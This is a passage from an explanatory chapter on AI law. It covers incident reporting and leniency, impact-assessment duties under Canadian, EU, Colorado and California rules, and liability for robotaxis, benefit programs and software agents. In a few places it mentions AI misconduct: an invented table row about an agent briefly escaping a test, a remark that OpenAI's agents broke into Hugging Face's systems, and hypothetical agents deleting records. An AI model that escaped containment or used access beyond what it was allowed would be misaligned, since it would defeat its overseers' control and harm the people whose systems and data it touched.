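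### Protecting those who report

Aviation shows that people report many mistakes when they do not fear punishment. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Because NASA is not the regulator, pilots can admit a mistake without giving their names to the body that issues their licences.

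AI companies have less reason to report incidents. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has tried to reassure companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That reassurance helps little if the reported facts are enough to support a fine.

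Protection can weaken deterrence, because a company that can escape most of the penalty by confessing has less reason to prevent the incident. How much less depends on whether anyone would have found out anyway. Suppose an incident carries a $10 million penalty, hiding it adds $1 million (SB 53's maximum for one violation), and a company that reports it under protection pays $2 million. The first two figures in each row below are what the company should expect to pay without protection.

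| Incident (invented) | Chance that outsiders find out | Expected cost of hiding it | Cost of reporting it | Cost of reporting it with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent briefly escapes from a test | 20% | $2.2 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian in a busy street | 90% | $9.9 million | $10 million | $2 million |

A company that cares only about money hides the escape if it has no protection, expecting to pay $2.2 million (20% of $11 million), but reports it and pays $2 million if it is protected. Protection therefore reduces deterrence by only about a tenth, and the authority hears about every escape instead of one in five. For the crash, the same protection cuts the expected cost from $9.9 million to $2 million and reveals little that the police would not have found out anyway.

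Leniency therefore makes sense for near misses that would otherwise stay secret, but not for public crashes. Legislators could also raise the penalty for hiding an incident. In the first row, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million before an unprotected company did better by reporting. SB 53's maximum is far below that, and a small company might not be able to pay such a fine. Any protection should also end if the company knowingly leaves information out of its report. Otherwise, a company in Cruise's position could get leniency while disclosing only part of what happened.

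The case for protecting individual employees is stronger, since they rarely profit from an incident and often know about it first. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who raise concerns, and requires large developers to give them an internal channel for raising them. At Cruise, any one of more than 100 people could have told the DMV about the dragging. Legal protection would not have guaranteed that someone did, but employees who expect to be fired for speaking up have good reason to leave it to a colleague.

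## Writing assessment and risk management into law

Besides requiring companies to report incidents, a law can require them to assess a system's effects, test it and keep its risks within limits before anything goes wrong. Many methods for this work, including ISO/IEC 42005 and NIST's framework, are voluntary, so vendors can skip them unless a statute, permit or contract makes them compulsory.

### The drafter's choices

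Suppose a parliament wants a law on programs that decide housing benefit claims. The drafter must first decide who has to comply. The vendor can repair the program and the housing department knows the claimants, so the law needs to place duties on both.

The drafter also has to choose what triggers the duty. A list of uses, such as benefits decisions and hiring, is easy to apply but goes out of date. A risk score can cover uses the drafter did not foresee, but the organisation that wants the system usually calculates the score.

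The law could require a procedure (the department must study the risk of wrong refusals) or a result (it must keep wrong refusals below a limit). It could let the department declare that it has complied, or make it wait for an authority's approval. An authority's review may catch a fault before anyone is hurt, but it takes time and expert staff. Publishing the assessment lets claimants and journalists find mistakes, though it might also reveal trade secrets or help people cheat. A breach also needs a consequence, such as a reprimand, a fine, a ban or the cancellation of every affected decision.

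| | Canada's Directive | EU AI Act | Colorado, from 2027 | Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Federal departments | Manufacturers and operators | Manufacturers and operators | The company that answers for the car, and licensed operators |
| Trigger | A system that makes or supports an official decision about someone | Listed uses and products | A system that influences decisions on, for example, jobs, housing or benefits | A car that drives with nobody watching the road |
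| Procedure or result | Procedure | Mostly procedure | Notices, explanations and human review | Result, supported by procedure |
| Approval before use | Internal, for high scores | Mostly the manufacturer's own declaration | None | Government authorisation |
| Publication | Assessment results | A public register, with exceptions | Notices to the people affected | A register of authorisations |
| After a breach | Administrative measures | Fines or removal from the market | A lawsuit by the state | Fines, loss of authorisation and, for some false safety information, prosecution |

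### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A statute can refer to a standard by name. Colorado's 2024 AI act listed NIST's framework among the benchmarks for judging whether an operator's risk-management programme was reasonable. The framework stayed voluntary, but a company that ignored it would have found it harder to show that its programme was reasonable.

The EU uses a **presumption of conformity**. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard and, if it is satisfactory, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers may use other methods, but they have to show that those methods meet the requirements, so most follow the standard.

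This gives standards bodies a lot of influence over what the law means in practice. The draft European standard on AI risk management, for example, sets no levels of acceptable risk. If the Commission accepted it in that form, a vendor could set a generous limit of its own and still be presumed to comply. Standards also usually cost money to read. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that such standards are part of EU law and that the public interest required their disclosure.

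A regulator can also require companies to meet a standard before granting them a permit. For example, it could refuse a permit to a robotaxi company whose safety case does not meet UL 4600. The duty would bind only companies that want a permit, but few could operate without one.

Purchase contracts are the quickest way to make these duties binding because they need no legislation. A city can refuse to pay for a housing program until the vendor delivers an assessment that follows ISO/IEC 42005. However, a contract normally binds only the parties to it. If the vendor skips the assessment and the city doesn't complain, a claimant who loses her home usually cannot enforce the clause.

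### Canada: duties that rise with the score

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is an internal government rule, not a statute. It requires departments to complete the scored questionnaire described earlier, publish the results before a system goes into production, and update them when the system's functions or scope change.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* puts the number of institutions bound by the Directive at about 97. The Directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, the armed forces, national security systems, cities or private companies. For the institutions it binds, it covers systems that use simple rules as well as machine learning, including systems that only advise an officer and pilots that affect real people.

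The Directive does not cover programs that merely apply straightforward criteria from a law or regulation, which could exclude some benefits programs. If a federal department ran the housing program and had chosen the 10% line itself, the Directive would apply. If a regulation set the line, the department could argue that the program involves no judgement and is therefore exempt. In either case, a cleaner's payment would stop if the program counted a corrected payslip twice.

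The duties increase with the impact level. The table shows the main ones as they stood before the government amended the Directive in June 2025.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description | Notice and a published description |
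| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A person decides | A person decides |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | The department's top official | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 2025 amendments were meant to strengthen transparency, testing, monitoring, and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

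Scaling the duties to the score saves effort on trivial systems, but it makes an accurate score very important, and the check on the score has a gap. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the department's answers first and to go no further until any discrepancies have been discussed and addressed. But peer review starts only at Level II, so an answer that wrongly keeps a system at Level I also exempts it from the review that would have caught the error. The employment insurance model, whose published answers contradicted each other, was at Level I. Reviewing a random sample of Level I assessments would close much of this gap with little extra work.

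The Directive reaches vendors through their contracts. Osler, a Canadian law firm, notes that the duty to comply falls on the department. But a department that uses proprietary software must keep the right to test it, and to let outsiders test it, for an audit, investigation or court case. A vendor that wants federal business therefore has to accept inspection. The housing department in the earlier example had no such right.

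The consequences of a breach are mostly internal. The Treasury Board can use its powers over departments and officials. The Directive requires departments to tell people how they can challenge a decision, but it doesn't invalidate a decision because the department skipped the assessment. A claimant would have to persuade a court that the decision is invalid under ordinary administrative law.

### The EU AI Act: most duties fall on the manufacturer

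The EU AI Act binds private companies as well as public bodies. It divides the work on a high-risk system between the manufacturer and the operator.

| | Manufacturer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manages risks, checks the data, designs the system so that people can oversee it, writes the technical file and instructions, and declares that it complies | Assigns competent people with the authority to oversee it |
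| During use | Collects data on performance, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, watches for problems, keeps logs, and stops use and informs the manufacturer if a serious risk appears |
| Towards the public | Registers most listed systems | Tells people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them |

Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently involve an outside assessment body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The vendor of a housing program would therefore assess its own compliance.

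Article 27 applies to far fewer organisations than the operator's other duties. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and operators that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The city's housing department therefore has to do one, but a private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants does not, even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

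Robotaxis are mostly outside the Act, because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval. A general-purpose software agent becomes high-risk if someone intends it for a listed use, such as judging benefit claims, but not merely because it is powerful. A firm that adapts an agent for such a use takes on the manufacturer's duties. The 2026 regulation then requires the original developer to give that firm documentation and technical access, and to disclose known failure modes. The developer is exempt if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use could exempt the company that has the most information from sharing it.

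#### The delay

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, postponed the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The European Union gives two main reasons for the new timetable. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that should supervise the rules. A company that prepared without standards might have had to redo its work once they appeared. The Commission estimates that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

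Civil society groups had called on the EU to halt any attempt to reopen the Act. The consumer organisation BEUC also objected to the delay and argued that the package went far beyond targeted changes. Niestadt adds that the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. But the delay is more than a technical change for anyone whom a faulty program refuses during those 16 months. The estimate of savings is also not accompanied by an estimate of the harm that earlier rules would have prevented.

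The case for waiting is strongest for the technical duties, because a vendor can reasonably ask what level of accuracy is required before it redesigns a product. The case is weaker for Article 27, because a city does not need a European standard to describe whom its program affects and how a claimant can complain.

The objections changed some of the text. The Commission had proposed to exempt manufacturers from registering a system on the high-risk list if they concluded that it posed no significant risk, for example because it performed a narrow task. Civil society groups and the data protection authorities opposed this, and the final regulation keeps the registration requirement but asks for fewer details. The Commission had also wanted to link the start date to the availability of standards. The final dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless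 the EU amends the law once more.

The Act will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. According to the regulation's introductory text, if one unit of a model was lawfully on the market before those dates, the manufacturer may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. In 2029, a bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring program that never went through the Act's checks. The rule spares companies from redesigning old products but gives them a reason to avoid improvements that might count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they change.

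### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it two years later. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* attributes the change to criticism that the original duties would stifle innovation.

| | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Central duty | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | Notices, explanations and records |
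| Impact assessment | Every year, by operators | None |
| Risk-management programme | Required of operators | None |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Required | Not required |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, and an appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review |

The 2024 act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, and its replacement does not repeal it until 1 January 2027. It may therefore have been formally in force for six months. But the attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce it while the new legislation was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

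#### What became of the duty to assess

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* does not require impact assessments or risk-management programmes. The nearest substitute is a manufacturer's duty to tell operators about the system's intended uses, training data and "known limitations", including known risks. The word "known" makes this much weaker than a duty to assess, because a manufacturer that tests less will have less to disclose.

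Individual explanations cannot replace an assessment either. If the housing program refused a claimant with irregular earnings, the new law would let her learn what part the program played and correct her income record. She would not learn that the program wrongly refuses people like her six times as often as people with a steady salary, and the law would not require anyone to find out.

Defenders of the new law can point out that Colorado's anti-discrimination laws still apply, and that the bill makes clear that automation is no excuse for violating them. A careful company will therefore continue to test for unequal results, but the 2024 act would also have required testing by careless companies that might now skip it.

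SB 26-189 is better on human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system, consider the primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". Review seems to need authority, independent information and enough time, and these requirements cover only the first two. An operator only has to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which may allow it to refuse when reviews are expensive.

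The law's scope is partly unclear. It covers decisions on public benefits, but it defines an operator as a person "doing business in Colorado", and a city might argue that paying benefits is not business. It also excludes some fraud-prevention technologies, and a welfare department might try to claim that exclusion for a model like Amsterdam's.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time position.

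#### The rules and the xAI lawsuit

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a draft on 11 August, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October. According to Byte Back (2026), the draft proposes standards for several points that the statute leaves open, including when a system "materially influences" a decision, what an explanation must contain and what counts as meaningful human review. It would also extend duties to "midstream" developers, which would matter for software agents that several firms build in turn.

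Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the 2024 act, arguing that it would make developers promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The US government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April 2026. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintended differences between groups while exempting some measures meant to increase diversity.

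Three days later the court paused the act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI could file a new motion or an amended complaint within 28 days of final rules or a replacement law. The governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May. Little of the original dispute remains, because the new law drops the duty of care that the lawsuit challenged. Companies could raise the constitutional argument again if another state requires them to prevent unequal results.

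#### California keeps the assessment

California's privacy agency, by contrast, approved rules on automated decisions and risk assessments in July 2025, which Mondaq (2025) describes as a shift towards transparency and consumer control. A business covered by the state's privacy law must assess the risks before it uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as one about someone's housing, job or credit. It must weigh the privacy risks against the benefits, with the stated goal of restricting or prohibiting the activity if the risks are greater. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before the rules took effect in January 2026. From April 2028 they must send the agency summary information, and the agency can demand the full assessments.

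A company that screens tenants in both states could therefore have to do a risk assessment under California's rules but not under Colorado's law. But California's rules apply only to businesses, so they don't cover a city's benefit program. They also cover automated decisions only if the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, whereas Colorado's law can apply when a person makes the final decision.

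### Permission before a car drives itself

Lawmakers often require products that can kill, such as medicines and aircraft, to be approved before use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies this approach to self-driving vehicles. A vehicle passes the Act's test only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A named company must be responsible for how the vehicle drives, and that company must be of good repute and financially sound. A service with no responsible person on board also needs a licensed operator.

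The Act's safety principles must aim for safer roads overall and for vehicles that meet the "careful and competent" benchmark discussed earlier. The government has aimed to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027, with permits for passenger pilots before then. Taxi-like pilots also need the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

California permits autonomous vehicles in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for tests with a safety driver, tests without one and general deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The authorities rely mostly on documents and data from the company, so their decisions are only as reliable as that information. But they can easily suspend a permit, as the DMV did with Cruise's.

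California has also added a requirement with a measurable deadline. Under a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can tell a company to keep its self-driving cars out of an area, such as the street around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal government does not approve vehicles before sale. Most of these standards concern equipment such as brakes and lights, not how well software drives. NHTSA can demand a recall if it later finds a defect. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from the standards, which is normally limited to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, proposed a much higher limit and a duty to prepare a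 safety case.

The UN rules adopted in June 2026 come in two parallel versions. One is for countries that approve vehicles in advance and accept each other's approvals, and the other is for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Neither version applies in a country until that country adopts it.

Prior approval works only if the authority can judge the evidence. The US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX after delegating much of the safety review to Boeing, and two crashes of the aircraft later killed 346 people. Approval is also harder for a software agent whose permissions a customer can change in an afternoon than for a car, whose driving software changes every few weeks or months. A regulator could approve a range of permissions for an agent and require a new application for any permission outside that range.

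### California's optional audits

An authority that lacks the staff to judge a system can rely on outside auditors. California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that no company has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also calls the framework voluntary. A company may pay its auditor the market rate, but the payment must not depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, though an auditor who hopes to be hired again may still have one.

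A company's main incentive to get an audit is that it may help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant but not conclusive, which seems sensible. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some injury claims, and so a strong reason to seek lenient auditors.

### A duty to assess or a duty to be safe

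The most common objection to procedural duties is that organisations can meet them on paper. For example, the Canadian department that gave the same explanation for dignity, privacy and duration still completed its form. An official can easily check whether an assessment exists, but needs time and expertise to judge its quality.

Such duties can nevertheless work. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied American states that required factories to plan how they would reduce pollution. Factories in those states cut their toxic releases more than factories in other states did. Making managers look for a problem can be enough if the remedy is cheap, but it is less promising when the remedy is expensive and the harm falls on someone else.

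A duty to achieve a result leaves the operator free to choose the method and protects claimants more directly. But it needs a limit, a measurement and a rule for uncertain cases. Suppose the law allows the housing program to wrongly refuse at most 4% of valid claims from people with irregular earnings, which was the caseworkers' rate in the earlier example. Independent examiners review 500 such claims. A program exactly at the limit would average 20 wrong refusals per sample, but could easily make 15 or 25 by chance. The law has to specify who benefits from this doubt. The table applies the usual 5% standard of statistical proof.

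| Rule | Evidence needed from 500 claims | A good program (3% wrong) | A bad program (6% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority must prove a breach | At least 28 wrong refusals | Less than 1% chance of being found in breach | 33% chance of escaping |
| The operator must prove compliance | At most 12 wrong refusals | 74% chance of failing | Less than 0.1% chance of passing |

If the authority bears the burden of proof, the bad program passes one time in three; if the operator bears it, the good program fails about three times in four. A larger sample of 1,000 claims would reduce the bad program's chance of passing under the first rule to about 10%. A legislature that sets a limit without specifying the sample and the burden of proof leaves the most important part of the standard to the courts.

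Error limits can also distort behaviour. A department could reduce its wrong refusals by leaving difficult claims undecided for months, so the law would have to limit delays as well. For very rare harms, such as deaths in robotaxi crashes, no practical sample is large enough to test whether a system meets its limit. Nobody knows how to set an error limit for an agent that does thousands of different tasks.

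Result-based duties suit harms that are frequent and measurable, such as wrong refusals and minor crashes. For rare disasters, the law has to rely more on hazard analysis, safety cases and restrictions on what a system may do, with an outsider checking the work. Most laws need both kinds of duty because most systems can cause both kinds of harm.

### A model clause

The clause below is for programs that decide benefit claims. The left column contains the law, and the right column gives the reason for each provision.

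| Text of the clause | The choice behind it |
|---|---|
| "This law applies to any program that refuses, reduces or stops a public benefit, unless a person has first examined the evidence and made the decision." | The trigger is what happens in practice. A caseworker's signature doesn't exempt a program if the caseworker only looked at its output. Simple rules count as well as machine learning. |
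| "At least 60 days before first use, the public body that pays the benefit must publish an impact assessment that names the groups most likely to suffer from errors." | The operator has this duty because it knows the claimants. Early publication gives them time to object. |
| "The manufacturer must test for the errors that the assessment identifies, and give the public body all the results." | The duty covers risks that the manufacturer could find, not only those it already knows. |
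| "The supervisory authority may forbid or restrict use at any time. If it does nothing within the 60 days, use may begin." | This is a compromise between self-declaration and approval. The authority can concentrate on the worst cases, but an understaffed one will let bad programs through. |
| "The program must not wrongly refuse a larger share of valid claims, overall or in any named group, than caseworkers did in the year before." | The clause requires a result and ties it to a baseline. The public body has to measure its caseworkers' errors first. If they were very high, the legislature should set a stricter limit. |
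| "Each year, an examiner chosen by the authority must check a random sample of 1,000 valid claims from each named group, or all of them if there are fewer." | The party under examination does not choose its examiner. The sample is large enough to detect most serious breaches. |
| "If the sample shows a higher error rate, the public body must publish the reason. If chance is an unlikely explanation, automatic refusals must stop." | Weak evidence leads to an inquiry and strong evidence to a halt, so neither side gets the full benefit of the doubt. |
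| "While automatic refusals are suspended, payments continue until a person has decided the case." | The public body bears the cost of the delay, which a claimant could afford less easily. |
| "A person whom a program refused without a published assessment may have the refusal cancelled and the claim decided again." | Claimants can enforce the duty themselves, even if the authority does nothing. |
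| "These duties apply to every update likely to change decisions and, after two years, to all programs already in use." | Old programs get time to comply but no permanent exemption, so a vendor gains little by leaving a faulty one unchanged. |

A clause for robotaxis would have to require express approval instead of a 60-day wait, because a mistake could kill someone before the first yearly check. For a software agent, the drafter would have to replace the error limit with a list of actions that need a person's approval, such as deleting the only copy of a record.

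## Deciding who pays for harm

The model clause lets a claimant have a wrongful refusal cancelled, but that does not compensate her for the home she lost in the meantime. Liability law determines who must pay for such losses. It also gives manufacturers, operators and owners a reason to prevent harms that no regulator has thought of, because a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money to avoid them. However, it works only if victims can identify the right defendant, prove their case and collect the money.

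### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm it causes only if it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. American courts often judge reasonable care with a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under that test, a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent.

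Suppose a robotaxi fleet is expected to cause €1 million of harm a year, and a €300,000 upgrade would halve that. The upgrade would prevent €500,000 of harm, so due care requires it.

| Per year | Without the upgrade | With the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the upgrade | €0 | €300,000 |
| Expected harm | €1,000,000 | €500,000 |
| Company's total cost under negligence | €1,000,000 | €300,000 |
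| Company's total cost under strict liability | €1,000,000 | €800,000 |

Both rules make the upgrade the cheaper choice. Even if a court made a negligent company pay only for the crashes that the upgrade would have prevented, the company would still owe €500,000. Under negligence, the injured people or their insurers bear the €500,000 of harm that remains after the upgrade, while under strict liability the company does.

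The liability rule also affects whether the company has a reason to run the service at all. If fares exceed all its other costs by €700,000 a year, then after the upgrade the company makes a profit of €400,000 under negligence and a loss of €100,000 under strict liability. If the fares reflect what the service is worth, the service does more harm than good, but only strict liability gives the company a reason to stop. The economist Steven Shavell set out this argument in 1980.

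Fares may not reflect all the benefits, though, because a robotaxi that keeps a drunk driver off the road protects people who never paid for the ride. In most American states, human drivers pay for harm only if they were negligent, so strict liability for robotaxis alone would raise fares and could push passengers back into more dangerous cars. Lawmakers can avoid this by applying the same liability rule to both kinds of car. Germany, for example, already holds the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable for most injuries, whether a person or a computer was driving.

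Strict liability has a practical advantage for autonomous systems. To prove negligence, an injured cyclist would have to show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, in software she has never seen. Under strict liability she would not have to show this, and the company, which knows the software, would work out which precautions are worth their cost.

### When the company cannot pay

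Neither rule works well if the possible damage exceeds what the company owns. For example, a firm with €5 million in assets might run a software agent with a 1% chance of causing €50 million of damage. The expected harm is €500,000, so society gains if the firm spends €100,000 on a precaution that removes the risk. But the firm can lose at most €5 million, so its own expected loss is only €50,000, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

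Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. A large company can create it deliberately by putting a risky product into a small subsidiary.

The firm would pay for the precaution only if it had more than €10 million at stake, since 1% of €10 million is €100,000. A law could give the firm a reason to pay by requiring insurance for the full €50 million. A premium that matched the risk would be about €500,000 without the precaution and close to nothing with it, so the firm would save about €400,000 by taking it. Victims would also be paid if harm still occurred. A compulsory minimum of €4 million would be too low, because the policy and the firm's own assets would total only €9 million.

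This depends on whether the insurer can observe the precaution. If it charges every firm the same premium, a firm gains nothing by taking the precaution and no longer risks its own €5 million by skipping it. Insurers can inspect logs, make the firm pay the first part of any claim, or refuse cover to firms without certain safeguards.

Software agents are harder to insure than cars because many of them can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a €100,000 loss. If the losses are independent, claims will usually total between €8 million and €12 million. If all the firms use the same model and any fault would hit them all, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of €1 billion in claims. The average is €10 million in both cases, but in the second the insurer must be able to pay €1 billion. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by making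 reactor operators buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, in return for a cap on their liability. A cap makes insurance easier to obtain, but victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it.

### The British rule: the insurer pays first

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to find out whether a camera, a software update or a badly maintained brake was to blame, or wait for others to settle that dispute.

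People inside the car can also claim. But the insurer may limit or refuse a policyholder's own claim if the policyholder made a forbidden software change or failed to install an update they ought to have known was critical to safety.

The rule is good for victims, but it puts pressure on manufacturers only if insurers can recover their money from them. Insurers have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, and Britain's product liability statute, which dates from 1987, does not clearly cover software. If an insurer cannot prove a defect, it will pass the cost on to car owners through higher premiums. This matters less for a robotaxi company that makes, owns and insures its own fleet, because it pays the premiums itself.

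### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has updated its product liability law to cover software. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the new law, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective products even if they were not negligent, but the claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. The directive therefore does not cover every harm a product causes. For example, a robotaxi that hits someone whom no car could have avoided is probably not defective.

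The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. Its replacement counts software and AI as products, whether they run on a device or online, but exempts free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

It also covers defects that appear after the sale. Manufacturers could previously avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose that defence if the defect comes from an update under their control, or from their failure to provide an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it is defective.

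#### Disclosure and presumptions

A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The claimant can then rely on presumptions, which the company may try to rebut.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
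|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in reasonably foreseeable use | A defect |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of such a defect | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is still excessively difficult for technical reasons, but a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

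The presumption in the last row could matter most for machine-learning systems, where even the manufacturer may be unable to explain a particular decision. But the directive does not define "excessive difficulty" or "obvious malfunction", and Jones Day expects national courts to interpret these terms differently. Sweden, for instance, regards the presumptions as effectively reversing the burden of proof.

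Manufacturers can still use the development-risk defence, which protects them if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may abolish this defence. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, lists nine countries that have kept it in their laws or bills, including Germany and Sweden, whereas Finland's bill leaves it out. Someone harmed by an undiscoverable fault in a learning system could therefore receive compensation in Finland but not in Sweden.

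#### Harms it covers, and countries that have adopted it

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim. The directive abolishes the €500 threshold for property damage and the caps on liability for personal injury. It does not cover purely financial loss, or privacy breaches and discrimination on their own. It also excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property or data used for work.

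EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Inside Privacy reported that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so by 17 August, and that Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills. Jones Day also counted a Polish draft in June. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a company. Courts there would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim might have a claim against the state for the delay.

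### A broken leg and a lost home

Suppose Germany has adopted the directive by 2027, and a robotaxi that comes onto the German market that year runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. Running the light looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court can presume a defect. A broken leg is typical of that defect, so the court can presume causation too. The company then has to prove otherwise.

The case is harder if the car had a green light but braked late in heavy rain. The cyclist would first need the sensor records and the software version, and might have to rely on the presumption for technically complex cases. In practice, she would probably claim from the car's keeper and motor insurer under German traffic law, and the insurer could then claim against the manufacturer under the directive.

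A car from 2025 would stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update after the start date brought it under the new ones. Robotaxi companies often replace their driving software, so much of an existing fleet could come under the directive within a few years.

Suppose the housing program counts a cleaner's corrected payslip twice and stops her payment, and she loses her home. The program is a product, and the double counting is clearly an error. But the directive does not cover the lost benefit, the rent she owes or the cost of moving, because these losses are purely financial. If the error mainly affects people with irregular earnings, it is also discriminatory, but discrimination alone does not give rise to a claim under the directive either.

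She might have a claim if the eviction caused depression that a doctor could diagnose. Even then, she would have to persuade the court that a program which miscalculates incomes is unsafe and not just inaccurate. She would also have to show that its error caused her illness, even though the city stopped the payment and the landlord evicted her. And she would have to sue the vendor, because the directive does not make the city liable merely for using the program.

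Her better options are an appeal, a claim against the city under national law, or compensation under the GDPR if the city broke data protection rules. Such claims can succeed when many people sue together. Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income data to demand repayment of welfare benefits from hundreds of thousands of people. In 2020 the government agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action, on top of refunds and cancelled debts.

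Whether the directive covers damage by a software agent depends on whose data the agent damages. If an agent deletes someone's family photos, the owner may have a claim under the directive. If it deletes a firm's only copy of its tax records, the firm has to rely on its contract or on national law. Because Hugging Face is a company, it could not have used the directive after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

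### What the withdrawn directive would have added

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, including claims against operators. It would have made existing national claims easier to prove without creating a new right to compensation.

Courts could have ordered manufacturers and operators to disclose evidence about high-risk systems that might have caused harm. If they refused, the court would have presumed that they had breached their duty of care. Courts could also have presumed that a proven breach caused the system's output. The claimant would still have had to show that the breach had probably influenced the output and that the output led to the damage.

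The proposal would have helped the cleaner more than the product directive does, because the proposal covered any harm that national law recognises, including financial loss and discrimination. She could have asked for the program's logs. If they had shown that the city ignored the instructions on human oversight, the court could have presumed that this failure caused the wrong refusal. But if the city had followed every rule, she would probably still have lost.

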